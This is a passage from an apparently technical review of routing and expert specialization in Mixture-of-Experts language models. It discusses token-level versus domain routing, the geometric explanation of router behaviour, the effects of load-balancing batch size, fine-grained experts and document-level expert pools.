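OpenMoE was trained from scratch, has 32 experts per layer, and routes strongly by token, yet it showed little domain specialization. Training from scratch and having many experts are therefore not enough to produce domain specialization, even if they help. The models also differ in their data, vocabulary, balancing and number of active experts. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models and change one factor at a time to isolate the cause.

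### The same counts on a newer model

Developers have since replaced the models tested in 2024, but researchers have extended some of the tests to newer ones. Lasy and colleagues repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through the model and examined an early, a middle and a late layer.

For each expert *E* and source *u*, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the OLMoE measure:

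$$\frac{p(u\mid E)}{p(u)}=\frac{p(E\mid u)}{p(E)}$$

The numerator on the right is domain specialization, and the denominator is the expert's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means the expert receives the same share of the source's tokens as it does of all tokens. If OLMoE's arXiv expert received as many tokens overall as each of the other experts, its value would be close to 8, the maximum for that model.

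In gpt-oss-20b, most values were close to 1, which supports the result for Mixtral. However, some of the experts that Lasy and colleagues picked at random had strong peaks for GitHub or arXiv, so the contrast with OLMoE may partly reflect a difference in emphasis. Muennighoff and colleagues highlighted experts far from chance, while Lasy and colleagues based their conclusion on the whole distribution.

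Lasy and colleagues also tested how well the token predicts which expert receives it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a predictor finds most of the tokens an expert receives and wrongly includes few others.

| What the predictor uses | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.740 | 0.730 |

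These scores come from one layer in each model. The features, which describe the hidden state, predict routing about equally well in both models, but the token predicts it much less well in gpt-oss-20b. In the other four layers tested, the token's score ranged from 0.343 to 0.472. Routing in this newer model is therefore not strongly context-independent.

The evidence above that routing settles early comes from OpenMoE and OLMoE, both from 2024. Testing this requires checkpoints, which Xue and colleagues did not have for Mixtral or DeepSeek-MoE.

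Counting which tokens go to each expert may also miss some specialization by subject, because an expert that receives every subject equally could still process them differently. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), the most important neurons inside an expert vary between domains more than routing can explain.

### Languages share experts in the middle layers

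Translation changes the words of a sentence while keeping its meaning. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses parallel sentences in English and 12 other languages to study routing in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft.

For each sentence, they averaged the router's weights over all tokens, which gave a distribution over the experts. They then compared the distribution *p* for the English sentence with the distribution *q* for its translation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

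$$D(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

*H* is entropy, the measure of spread that Zoph and colleagues used for mask tokens. The divergence is zero if both sentences use the experts in the same proportions, and highest if they have no experts in common. Bandarkar and colleagues adjusted the divergence because routing becomes more concentrated in later layers, which would otherwise distort comparisons between layers.

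In general, routing for other languages diverged more from routing for English in the first and last layers than in between. Qwen3 had the clearest pattern. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the pattern appeared only with the first two layers excluded. That model's first layer used the same few experts for every language. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, most languages didn't follow the pattern, but French and Chinese did.

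Routing by token alone doesn't easily explain this, since an English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens. The router in the middle layers must respond to something more abstract. That could be meaning or, as with the ST-MoE expert that received both "for" and "pour", grammatical role. An average over a whole sentence can't distinguish the two.

A comparison of subjects gives some evidence that meaning affects routing. Routing for medical and mathematical text differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, the reverse of the pattern for languages, though the effect was weaker. But the medical and mathematical texts were instructions and exercises, while the general ones were ordinary sentences, so format could have affected the routing too.

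The models tended to score higher on a reading test in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between routing divergence from English and accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE and between −0.60 and −0.40 in gpt-oss-20b. This correlation could arise simply because a model was trained on more text in some languages, which might improve both its reading and its routing in those languages.

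Bandarkar and colleagues therefore identified experts that were much more active on English mathematics problems than on general text, then raised the router's scores for them in the middle layers while the model solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Doing this in layers just outside the middle ones made results worse.

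These gains are small, and some of them may come from Bandarkar and colleagues adjusting the method for each model. Accuracy in English fell slightly in all three models. Still, the results suggest that the selected experts help solve mathematics problems and don't merely receive mathematical symbols.

There were few such experts. In Qwen3, the experiment used 22 of the 3,584 in the middle layers, or about 0.6%. A looser definition would have included more, but most experts were about as active on mathematics as on general text. An average over all experts could easily hide the few that specialize by subject.

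## Why the router follows surface features

BASE, ST-MoE and OpenMoE have quite different designs, but in all three, some experts specialized in tokens with shared surface features. Nothing in training rewards a language model for sending possessives, for example, to one expert. The router learns from prediction errors and from the pressure to balance the load across experts, neither of which has anything to do with grammar.

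Researchers have proposed two main explanations. Lewis and colleagues suggested that tokens share an expert because similar words tend to follow them. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that a router is a linear function of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. Both explanations could be true, but they rest on different evidence, and different results would refute them.

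### Similar words, similar predictions

Lewis and colleagues didn't develop their suggestion beyond a single sentence, but the argument is presumably as follows. After "his" or "their", a text usually continues with a noun or an adjective. An expert helps by adding a vector to the hidden state to make the right continuations more probable. If "his" and "their" need nearly the same vector, one set of parameters can produce it for both, and every occurrence of either word trains those parameters in the same direction.

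Sending similar tokens to the same expert could lower the prediction error, as an extreme case shows. Suppose each expert could add only one fixed vector, whatever the hidden state. The right vector is (1, 0) for "his" and "their", and (0, 1) for "said" and "noting". If one expert takes the possessives and another takes the verbs, each can add exactly the right vector. If each expert takes one possessive and one verb, the best it can add is (0.5, 0.5), which misses both targets by a squared distance of 0.5. Training that reduces this error would favour grouping the possessives and verbs separately.

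A real expert has thousands of neurons and can return (1, 0) for "his" and (0, 1) for "said", so sorting helps only to the extent that the expert runs short of parameters. Sorting could even do harm. In the hash experiments of Roller and colleagues, the model predicted text worse when similar tokens shared an expert than when a random table assigned tokens to experts.

That result is evidence against the idea that grouping lowers the loss, but it isn't conclusive. Roller and colleagues built their groups from token vectors, and two tokens can have similar vectors without having similar next words. The result also doesn't show that grouped tokens have different next words.

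The best evidence on continuations comes from OLMoE, where Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in later layers depended more on the predicted token than on the current one. In layer 7, the pattern varied by expert. Expert 37 was the router's first choice for every "Sunday" and "Christmas", and for 91% of the positions where the next token was "days". Expert 3 was the first choice for 91% of the occurrences of "brother", but for at most 36% of the positions before any next token in its list. Expert 48 was more closely associated with the next token. It was the first choice for 60% of the positions where the next token was "except", but for at most 42% of the occurrences of any current token.

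These percentages can't show that the prediction determines the routing, because the current word influences both. A stricter test would be to take words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, and check whether those that share an expert have more similar continuations than those that don't. If their continuations were no more similar, the explanation would fail. Lewis and colleagues did not make this comparison.

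### A router with two experts

The geometric explanation starts from how a router computes its scores. Suppose expert A has the router vector (1, 0), expert B has (0, 1), and each token goes to the expert with the higher score. Suppose also that the hidden state at "bank" is the sum of a fixed word part, (2, 0), and a context part that varies between texts.

| Context part | Hidden state | Score for A | Score for B | Chosen expert |
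|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) | 2 | −0.5 | A |
| (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | B |
| (0, −3) | (2, −3) | 2 | −3 | A |

The same router handles all four rows. It always sends "bank" to A in the top two rows, where the context is weak, and a researcher would record context-independent routing. In the bottom two rows, where the context is strong, it splits the word between the two experts.

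The general rule follows from linearity, which means that the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. If *a* is the word part and *c* is the context part, A wins when

$$(w_A-w_B)\cdot a+(w_A-w_B)\cdot c>0$$

In the example, the word contributes 2 to this total, and the four contexts contribute −0.5, 0.5, −3 and 3. Only a context that contributes less than −2 can change the choice. Even a large context part can leave the choice unchanged. For instance, (5, 5) would add 5 to both scores.

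In early layers, the router should group words by surface features, because the hidden state is still close to the token's own vector and words with similar vectors should go to the same experts. Attention adds context layer by layer, so routing should depend increasingly on context. (In a real model the token's vector and the context don't stay separate, because every layer computes its update from their sum.) If changing the surrounding text altered a word's experts as much in the first layer as in the middle of the network, that would be evidence against this explanation.

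### Word and context, layer by layer

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured this in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and uses 8 of 256 experts in each. They had the model write a sorting function in C and followed several candidates wherever the next token was uncertain. This produced 851 complete programs, many of them nearly identical. They grouped the programs that compiled to the same assembly code, aligned them, and compared the experts chosen at matching positions.

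Their measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of experts that two positions share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Two positions with six of their eight experts in common score 6/10, or 0.6. Random routing would give about 0.016. Within groups of equivalent programs, they found:

| Layer | Same token at both positions | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
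| 14 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 34 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

In the first layer, two occurrences of the same token share about seven of their eight experts, while two different tokens share just over one. By layer 14, occurrences of the same token share about six and different tokens share about three. The geometric explanation predicts a change in this direction.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates in the first layers and context dominates in the middle ones. Their figures support the claim about the first layers better than the claim about the middle ones, since identical tokens in layer 14 still share about twice as many experts as different tokens do. Some of the overlap between different tokens is also unrelated to context. One expert in layer 14 ran on 67% of all tokens, so two unrelated positions would both use it about 45% of the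 time. The random baseline of 0.016 assumes that all experts are used equally often, which makes the overlap seem more significant than it is.

However, the programs answered the same prompt and resembled one another, so the surrounding text varied much less than in ordinary writing. When Hayashi and colleagues followed 20 pairs of programs from the point where they diverged, the similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.58 to 0.29 after 200 steps. Few positions still had identical tokens by then, and those may not have been typical. But the drop suggests that a word's experts can change a great deal when the surrounding text differs.

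In a smaller comparison, Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text. The experts gpt-oss-20b used for the word overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical setting. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with eight layers of 1,024 experts, 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between a text about rivers and one about finance. A word such as "Tuesday" would probably have changed experts less, because it doesn't have two unrelated meanings as "bank" does.

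These results conflict with the context-independent routing found in OpenMoE. Wang and colleagues attribute that finding to insufficient training, and Hayashi and colleagues suspect it comes from not separating the layers. Nobody has tested either suggestion by training OpenMoE longer or repeating the comparison on it.

In OLMoE, words were tied to particular experts more strongly in later layers than in early ones, so not every model fits the expected pattern, in which routing gradually depends less on the word and more on its context. Part of the reason may be that later hidden states reflect the predicted word, which often depends heavily on the current one.

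### What Wang and colleagues proved

Wang and colleagues state the geometric explanation as an inequality. Let *W* be the router matrix, whose rows are the experts' vectors, and let *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* be the hidden states of two tokens. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the *r* main directions of the hidden states, those that account for most of their total size. Then

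$$\|Wh_i-Wh_j\|\le\|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i-h_j)\|+\|W(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\|$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. On the right, ‖*W*Π‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector along the main directions, and ‖Π(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*)‖ is the distance between the hidden states along those directions. The last term covers everything else.

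The proof starts from the router's linearity, which makes the difference between the scores equal to *W* applied to the difference between the states. The difference between the states is the sum of a part along the main directions and a remainder. By the triangle inequality, the length of the score difference is at most the sum of the lengths of these two parts after *W* is applied, and the stretching factor limits the length of the main part.

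In the example with experts A and B, the router never lengthens a vector, so the factor is 1. The states (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are a distance of 1 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 1 in total.

The inequality holds for any matrix, including an untrained router's, so it needs no assumption about language or training. Wang and colleagues then drop the last term, which requires the hidden states to lie mostly along the main directions. They checked this in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the remainder was tiny with *r* = 1,200, but that value counts more than half of the model's 2,048 directions as main.

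The remainder can also affect which experts the router chooses. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens from mathematical texts, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only have been swaps in rank.

Tokens with similar router scores can still go to different experts. If a router picks one expert per token, a token that scores 1.01 for expert A and 1 for expert B goes to A, while a token that scores 1 for A and 1.01 for B goes to B. In a model that selects eight experts per token, a small difference in scores can swap the eighth and ninth experts, so similar tokens will share most of their experts but not necessarily all.

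The inequality sets no minimum difference between scores, and very different hidden states can produce the same scores. Mixtral's router turns 4,096 numbers into eight scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 4,088 independent directions without affecting them. The abstract's claim that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage is therefore too strong. Wang and colleagues write later in the paper that inputs with different hidden states can activate similar experts.

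They also prove that, for a simplified balancing loss and small scores, load balancing pushes the router to ignore what all tokens share, much as A and B ignored the context (5, 5).

### The tests on five models

Wang and colleagues checked the inequality in practice by running 16 passages of web text through five trained MoE models. For every pair of tokens in each model's middle layer, they plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the router scores.

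The points formed a triangle in all five models. Pairs with similar hidden states necessarily had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states had scores that ranged from similar to very different. The few outliers involved the first token of a passage, whose hidden state is often unusually large.

They repeated the comparison for whole passages, 100 from the web and 100 from mathematical texts. They averaged the hidden states in each passage and counted how often it used each expert. Passages with more similar averages used a more similar mix of experts. Two passages of the same kind tended to have more similar averages than a web passage and a mathematical one.

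Domain specialization thus has the same explanation as shallow specialization. If medical texts have hidden states unlike those of other texts, the router will tend to send them to different experts. The same mechanism can explain both OLMoE's family-word expert and its near-exclusive arXiv expert. But because this explanation covers both outcomes, it can't be used to predict which one a model will show.

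### Why the patterns are hard to read

Even if hidden states determine routing, looking at a text may not be enough to predict which experts it will use. Wang and colleagues report three experiments in which such predictions failed.

The best-known experiment uses 30 questions from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with solutions by 60 reasoning models. It measures expert usage on these solutions in three MoE models. The 60 models apparently only wrote the solutions, since expert 3 in one model has no counterpart in another and comparing their own experts directly would be meaningless.

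For each solution, Wang and colleagues took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing, and compared the sets by Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about 60% both for solutions to the same question by different models and for solutions to different questions by the same model. It was clearly higher only for repeated solutions by one model to one question, and this held in every layer.

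The 60% figure means little by itself. If the load were almost even, a set that covers 80% of the routing would contain nearly 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. Comparing the conditions is more useful, because it shows that who wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which problem it solved.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that expert usage defies intuition, because solutions to the same problem ought to use the same experts. The result is much less surprising if you expect routing to follow surface features, since models differ in the phrases they use most, their layout and how they write formulas, and all of these change the tokens. We also can't learn much about domain specialization from the experiment, because every solution was about competition mathematics.

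Another experiment tested Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, on pairs of related requests. Some pairs asked for different concepts in the same style, some for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and some for solutions in different languages. While reading the requests, the model used nearly the same experts for both requests in each pair. Once it began to answer, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and which would happen could not be predicted from the requests. Many routing studies run existing text through a model, and this result suggests that they may miss what happens when the model writes.

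In the last experiment, unrelated texts used the same experts. A difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon had almost identical expert usage in the final layers of gpt-oss-20b. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four subjects, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers.

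They suspect the cause is that gpt-oss-20b opens every reply with the same few tokens, which the last layers may already be preparing. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect, and an instruction-following model that doesn't write out its reasoning showed nothing similar. This remains a hypothesis, and it is less convincing for the middle of a prompt, where the next token belongs to the prompt rather than the reply.

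Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding expert specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which researchers can't yet do even in models without experts. They don't expect routing to match human ideas of similarity unless developers train for it explicitly. The word lists from BASE and OLMoE are consistent with this, because an expert can have a recognizable preference for numbers even if nobody can predict which experts a model will use for a particular problem.

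### What geometry leaves open

The example with two experts assumes that the router's vectors point in directions where words differ. If the vectors were (0, 1) and (0, −1) instead, the word part would have no effect on routing. The states (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) would go to different experts, even though the word part is four times as large as the context part. So word identity can dominate the hidden state without determining which expert is chosen.

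Wang and colleagues report that trained routers tend to align with the main directions of their data. Consistent with this, the routers they tested scored passages less decisively when the tokens were shuffled or reversed. But this alignment results from training, and the inequality doesn't explain it.

The hidden states are also a result of training, and they develop together with the router. In the BASE layer, training moves the router vector *w* toward hidden states on which the expert *f* is useful. The same gate sends a correction to the hidden state *h*:

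$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right)_{\text{gate}}=\sigma(z)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr)\,\bigl(g\cdot f(h)\bigr)\,w,\qquad z=h\cdot w$$

This is the earlier formula for the router vector with *h* and *w* swapped, so when the expert helps, training adjusts the earlier layers to move *h* toward *w*. If "his" and "their" both benefit from the same expert, training pushes the hidden states of both words toward the same vector, making them more alike. Similar hidden states can therefore result from shared routing as well as cause it.

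Two studies tested how much the router has to learn. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* describes small models whose routers kept their random starting values throughout training. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, removed the router matrix and used eight of the 768 numbers in the hidden state directly as the scores of the eight experts. This is equivalent to fixing the router vectors at (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, as in the example with A and B.

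The table gives perplexities (lower is better). The two columns come from different models and test texts, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Routing | *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* | Mohamud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Random router, fixed from the start | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| Entries of the hidden state as scores | not tested | 27.4 |
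| Random choices that keep changing | 26.9 | 34.6 |

A learned router performs barely better than a fixed one, while constantly changing assignments perform much worse. Mohamud and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs each and found an average prediction loss of 2.711 with a learned router and 2.712 without one.

*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* suggests that the hidden states adapt to a frozen router. That is plausible, since the gate's correction still changes *h* when *w* is fixed. But good performance alone doesn't prove it. Even without such adaptation, a fixed random router consistently sends similar states to the same expert, and earlier work on hash layers showed that a consistent but arbitrary assignment can work well.

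Mohamud and colleagues looked for adaptation directly. They plotted tokens by the entries used for routing, coloured them by expert, and saw clearer clusters than when they plotted other entries chosen at random. The comparison is partly circular, because the routing entries also determine each token's expert and therefore its colour.

Over about 4.5 million token positions, one expert received many punctuation marks and spaces, while others received numbers, function words or fragments from inside words. The model had neither a router matrix nor a balancing loss, so experts can come to group tokens by surface features without either. This suggests looking for the cause in the hidden states and how prediction shapes them.

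The suggestion by Lewis and colleagues may be part of the answer. A language model computes its next-word scores by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, so two tokens with the same likely continuations need final states that agree in every direction affecting those probabilities. Training should therefore give "his" and "their" similar hidden states, especially in later layers, and a linear router would tend to group them. If this is right, the grouping needn't reduce the loss, and the poor results Roller and colleagues got with clustered tokens don't count against this explanation.

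One way to test this would be to train the same model with and without experts and compare how tightly words of one kind cluster in the hidden states. Tighter clusters in the model with experts would mean that routing helps to produce them, while no difference would mean that the router only picks up similarities that learning to predict text already creates. The router could also follow surface features because much of the routing settles early in training, perhaps before the hidden states carry much context.

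Even a clear result wouldn't explain why a router sorts tokens more by word class than by topic. Middle-layer hidden states contain information about both, and the same inequality would hold if the router's vectors pointed in directions that distinguish medicine from law.

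## How training choices change what experts specialize in

Something in training must lead the router to favour word class over topic. When Zoph and colleagues found no experts in ST-MoE that specialised in particular languages, they suspected load balancing but couldn't confirm that it was the cause. Later researchers trained otherwise similar models with different balancing, and others varied the size of the experts, the type of router, or how freely each token can be routed. These experiments test the explanations better than lists of the words routed to each expert, which describe only the finished model.

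### When balancing penalizes domain experts

The usual balancing penalty for a layer with *N* experts is

$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability that the router gives that expert across the batch. The share is based on a count, which a tiny change in the router's parameters usually doesn't change, so training can't adjust it directly. Training adjusts the probabilities instead, and the penalty lowers an expert's probabilities more when its share is larger.

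Suppose a layer has four experts and the training text has four domains (law, medicine, code and sport), each with its own expert. The router sends each token to its domain's expert with probability 1. In a batch of legal text, the legal expert has a share of 1 and an average probability of 1, and the others have 0 for both, so the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the router does the same in a batch that mixes the four domains equally, every share and every average probability is 1/4, so the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1, the value for an even load.

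Now suppose that the four experts divide tokens by word class, and that each class makes up a quarter of any text.

| How the experts divide the text | Batch from one domain | Batch with all four domains |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per domain | 4 | 1 |
| One expert per word class | 1 | 1 |

Balancing within small batches therefore penalizes domain experts and leaves word-class experts alone. Balancing over large mixed batches treats the two alike.

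The older penalty that Shazeer and colleagues used has the same property. It is proportional to the squared coefficient of variation of the load, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. When the router is certain, this squared coefficient is 3 for the legal batch and 0 for the mixed one, and the formula above equals one plus that value.

### Balancing over more text at once

Most training software computes the penalty separately on each processor's few passages, then averages the results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that developers often fill a processor's batch with passages from a single domain, the case that scores 4.

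They fix this by having the processors exchange the shares *f<sub>i</sub>*, which are only *N* numbers. Each processor then multiplies the shares for the whole batch by its own probabilities. In the example, the processor with legal text would use a share of 1/4 for every expert. Because its probabilities sum to one, it would get 4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1 whatever probabilities its router produced. So once the overall load is even, the penalty no longer pushes legal tokens away from the legal expert. If the processors can't hold the whole batch at once, the software adds up the counts over several steps and resets them after each update.

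Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes this way, on passages of 4,096 tokens:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Passages balanced together | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with running counts | 5.862 → 5.779 |

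The improvements are between 1.4% and 3%. The 15-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48.1% to 54.3%, though its score on a Chinese exam stayed the same. In the smallest model, balancing over eight passages instead of two helped more than running six experts per token instead of four, even though the extra experts take far more computation.

A larger batch is more varied than a small one and gives a steadier estimate of the load. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues estimated the load from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a small batch has. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and well below the 8.167 for ordinary small batches. The improvement therefore came from variety, as Lewis and colleagues had assumed when they added the shuffle to BASE layers.

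Weakening the load-balancing penalty does not solve the problem. Cutting its weight to a half and to an eighth hardly changed perplexity (8.154 and 8.159). The problem also occurs in models that instead balance the load by adjusting a number added to each expert's score. With that method, perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when the adjustment used 512 passages instead of 4.

Balancing over more passages also helps more when it starts early. A model that balanced over 2 passages for the first tenth of training and 512 after that got only about 54% of the benefit, and one that switched halfway got a third. This fits the finding in OpenMoE and OLMoE that much of the routing settles early.

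### What the experts received

Qiu and colleagues then counted how often the router selected each expert on text from different domains. If the router used all experts equally, each one's selection frequency would be about 6% at most in these models. With small-batch balancing, no expert exceeded 15% on code or mathematics, and the frequencies were nearly equal on English literature. With large-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics, and the router gave its chosen experts higher scores. Because the balancing penalty pushes scores toward equality, Qiu and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that routing had become more useful for prediction.

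This supports the idea that small-batch balancing holds back domain specialization, but it doesn't show that the experts stopped following surface features. Three kinds of Chinese text (instructions, law and literature) shared many of their busiest experts, which hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code. An expert that specializes in common Chinese characters would produce the same result. General English text had few very busy experts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on how often each expert was selected, and they didn't check whether a given word went to different experts in different domains.

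Developers have a practical reason to keep small-batch balancing. In the largest model, each training step took 5.8% longer with large-batch balancing, mostly because the load on individual processors became uneven. Adding back a small-batch penalty at 1% of the weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, and perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### More experts, and smaller ones

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor specialization to the small number of experts and the overlap in what they learn. A layer with 8 or 16 experts can't give each subject its own, so every expert has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge. The overlap arises because tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that a few large experts must each cover unrelated material.

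DeepSeekMoE splits every expert into smaller ones and runs proportionally more of them, which gives the router more combinations to choose from without changing the amount of computation. With 16 experts and two per token, there are 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight of the 64, there are more than 4.4 billion. DeepSeekMoE also uses a shared expert that runs on every token, so that the others don't all need to learn the same basics.

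Dai and colleagues compared this design with GShard, an earlier Google design, in models with 2 billion parameters. The GShard model ran two of its 16 experts on each token, while the DeepSeekMoE model ran one shared expert and seven of 63 others. After 100 billion training tokens, DeepSeekMoE's prediction loss was 1.808 and GShard's was 1.867. GShard needed experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. Adding a shared expert to GShard improved most test results, and then splitting the other experts into smaller ones improved overall performance further.

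Dai and colleagues measured specialization by how hard the experts were to replace. They switched off the highest-scoring experts for each token and let the router choose from the rest. This raised the loss more in DeepSeekMoE than in the enlarged GShard model, although both had started from the same loss. When they removed DeepSeekMoE's shared expert and ran one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414.

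These tests suggest that smaller experts overlap less, but they don't measure what the experts specialize in. An expert for question marks could be as hard to replace as one for medicine. More experts allow finer divisions of any kind, whether into diseases or into types of pronoun. Xue and colleagues saw context-independent routing in several models, including DeepSeek-MoE. Qiu and colleagues trained models that also had small experts and shared ones, and these models showed little domain specialization until they changed the balancing.

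### The router and the training recipe

Another possible cause is the router's scoring rule. The usual score is the dot product of the hidden state and the router vector, which depends on their lengths and directions, while a cosine router compares only their directions. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* tests both in small models with four layers of 256 experts, trained on Wikipedia articles. The study uses two training schedules and three random starts for each router.

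The models otherwise used the same recipe. The penalty applied only when an expert's average probability fell below a floor or rose above a ceiling near the even share, and it excluded the padding tokens used to fill short passages. One schedule started with one expert per token and the other with two, and both later increased to four.

To measure how well an expert's tokens belonged together, the study had a separate language model rate the similarity of its top 20 tokens:

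| Experts per token at the start | Cosine router | Ordinary router |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| Two | 0.326 | 0.325 |

Specialization depended on the training schedule and hardly at all on the router. Perplexity was also close, with the ordinary router slightly better than the cosine router on the first schedule (12.45 to 12.57) and slightly worse on the second (12.57 to 12.52). The study therefore attributes specialization to the training recipe, and says the advantage of cosine routing is that its scores are easier to inspect.

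Three language models then classified the experts in two models, one for each router. Depending on the classifier, 44% to 54% of experts specialized in grammar or form, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, 18% to 37% specialized in topics, and the rest were mixed. The proportions didn't differ significantly between the routers. The study concludes that grammatical experts are the majority, but only part of the 44% to 54% range is above half.

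The study shows that the training recipe can make experts' word lists more coherent. But because both classified models followed the schedule that starts with one expert, it can't show whether a different recipe would have replaced grammatical experts with topical ones. There is stronger evidence that the type of router makes little difference, at least in models this small.

### Sorting documents before training

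The most reliable way to make experts specialize in subjects is to train each one on its own set of documents. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, using a method called C-BTM (Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge). They sorted documents into between 2 and 128 clusters of similar size, made a copy of an existing language model for each cluster, and trained each copy separately on its cluster. Each expert is a complete language model, not part of a layer.

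To predict the next token *x<sub>t</sub>*, C-BTM compares the text so far with the centre of each cluster and takes a weighted average of the experts' predictions:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad w_j\propto e^{-d_j^2/T}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is expert *j*'s prediction, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the distance to its cluster's centre, and *T* controls how strongly the nearest clusters dominate. C-BTM can save computation by using only the nearest few experts.

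The clustering compares documents by their vocabulary after removing very common words and replacing all numbers with one placeholder, so it discards much of what the experts in BASE and ST-MoE specialized in. Every expert still has to process articles, commas and numbers, because every document contains them.

At the largest training budget, 168 billion tokens, 16 clusters worked best. Running only the four nearest of the 16 experts (5.2 billion parameters in total) matched the perplexity of a single 6.7-billion-parameter model that took 3.5 times as much computation to train. Gururangan and colleagues also report that their clusters worked about as well as known document categories and much better than random clusters.

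Grouping similar documents evidently helps complete models, even though grouping similar tokens made hash layers worse.

C-BTM also did better than a 32-expert MoE model at large budgets, but this is weak evidence against routing by token. Both methods started from the same trained model, and the MoE version became unstable and ended up worse than an ordinary model without experts. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that converting the trained model to an MoE model caused this.

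### EMO: one pool of experts per document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) apply a similar idea inside a single MoE model. During training, they only require all tokens in a document to choose their experts from a common pool, without sorting the documents or labeling their subjects.

The router first computes its probabilities for every token in the document and averages them. The *d* experts with the highest averages form the pool, and each token then picks its favourites from it. Suppose there are four experts, a pool has two, and a document consists of three tokens:

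| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| patient | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| dose | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

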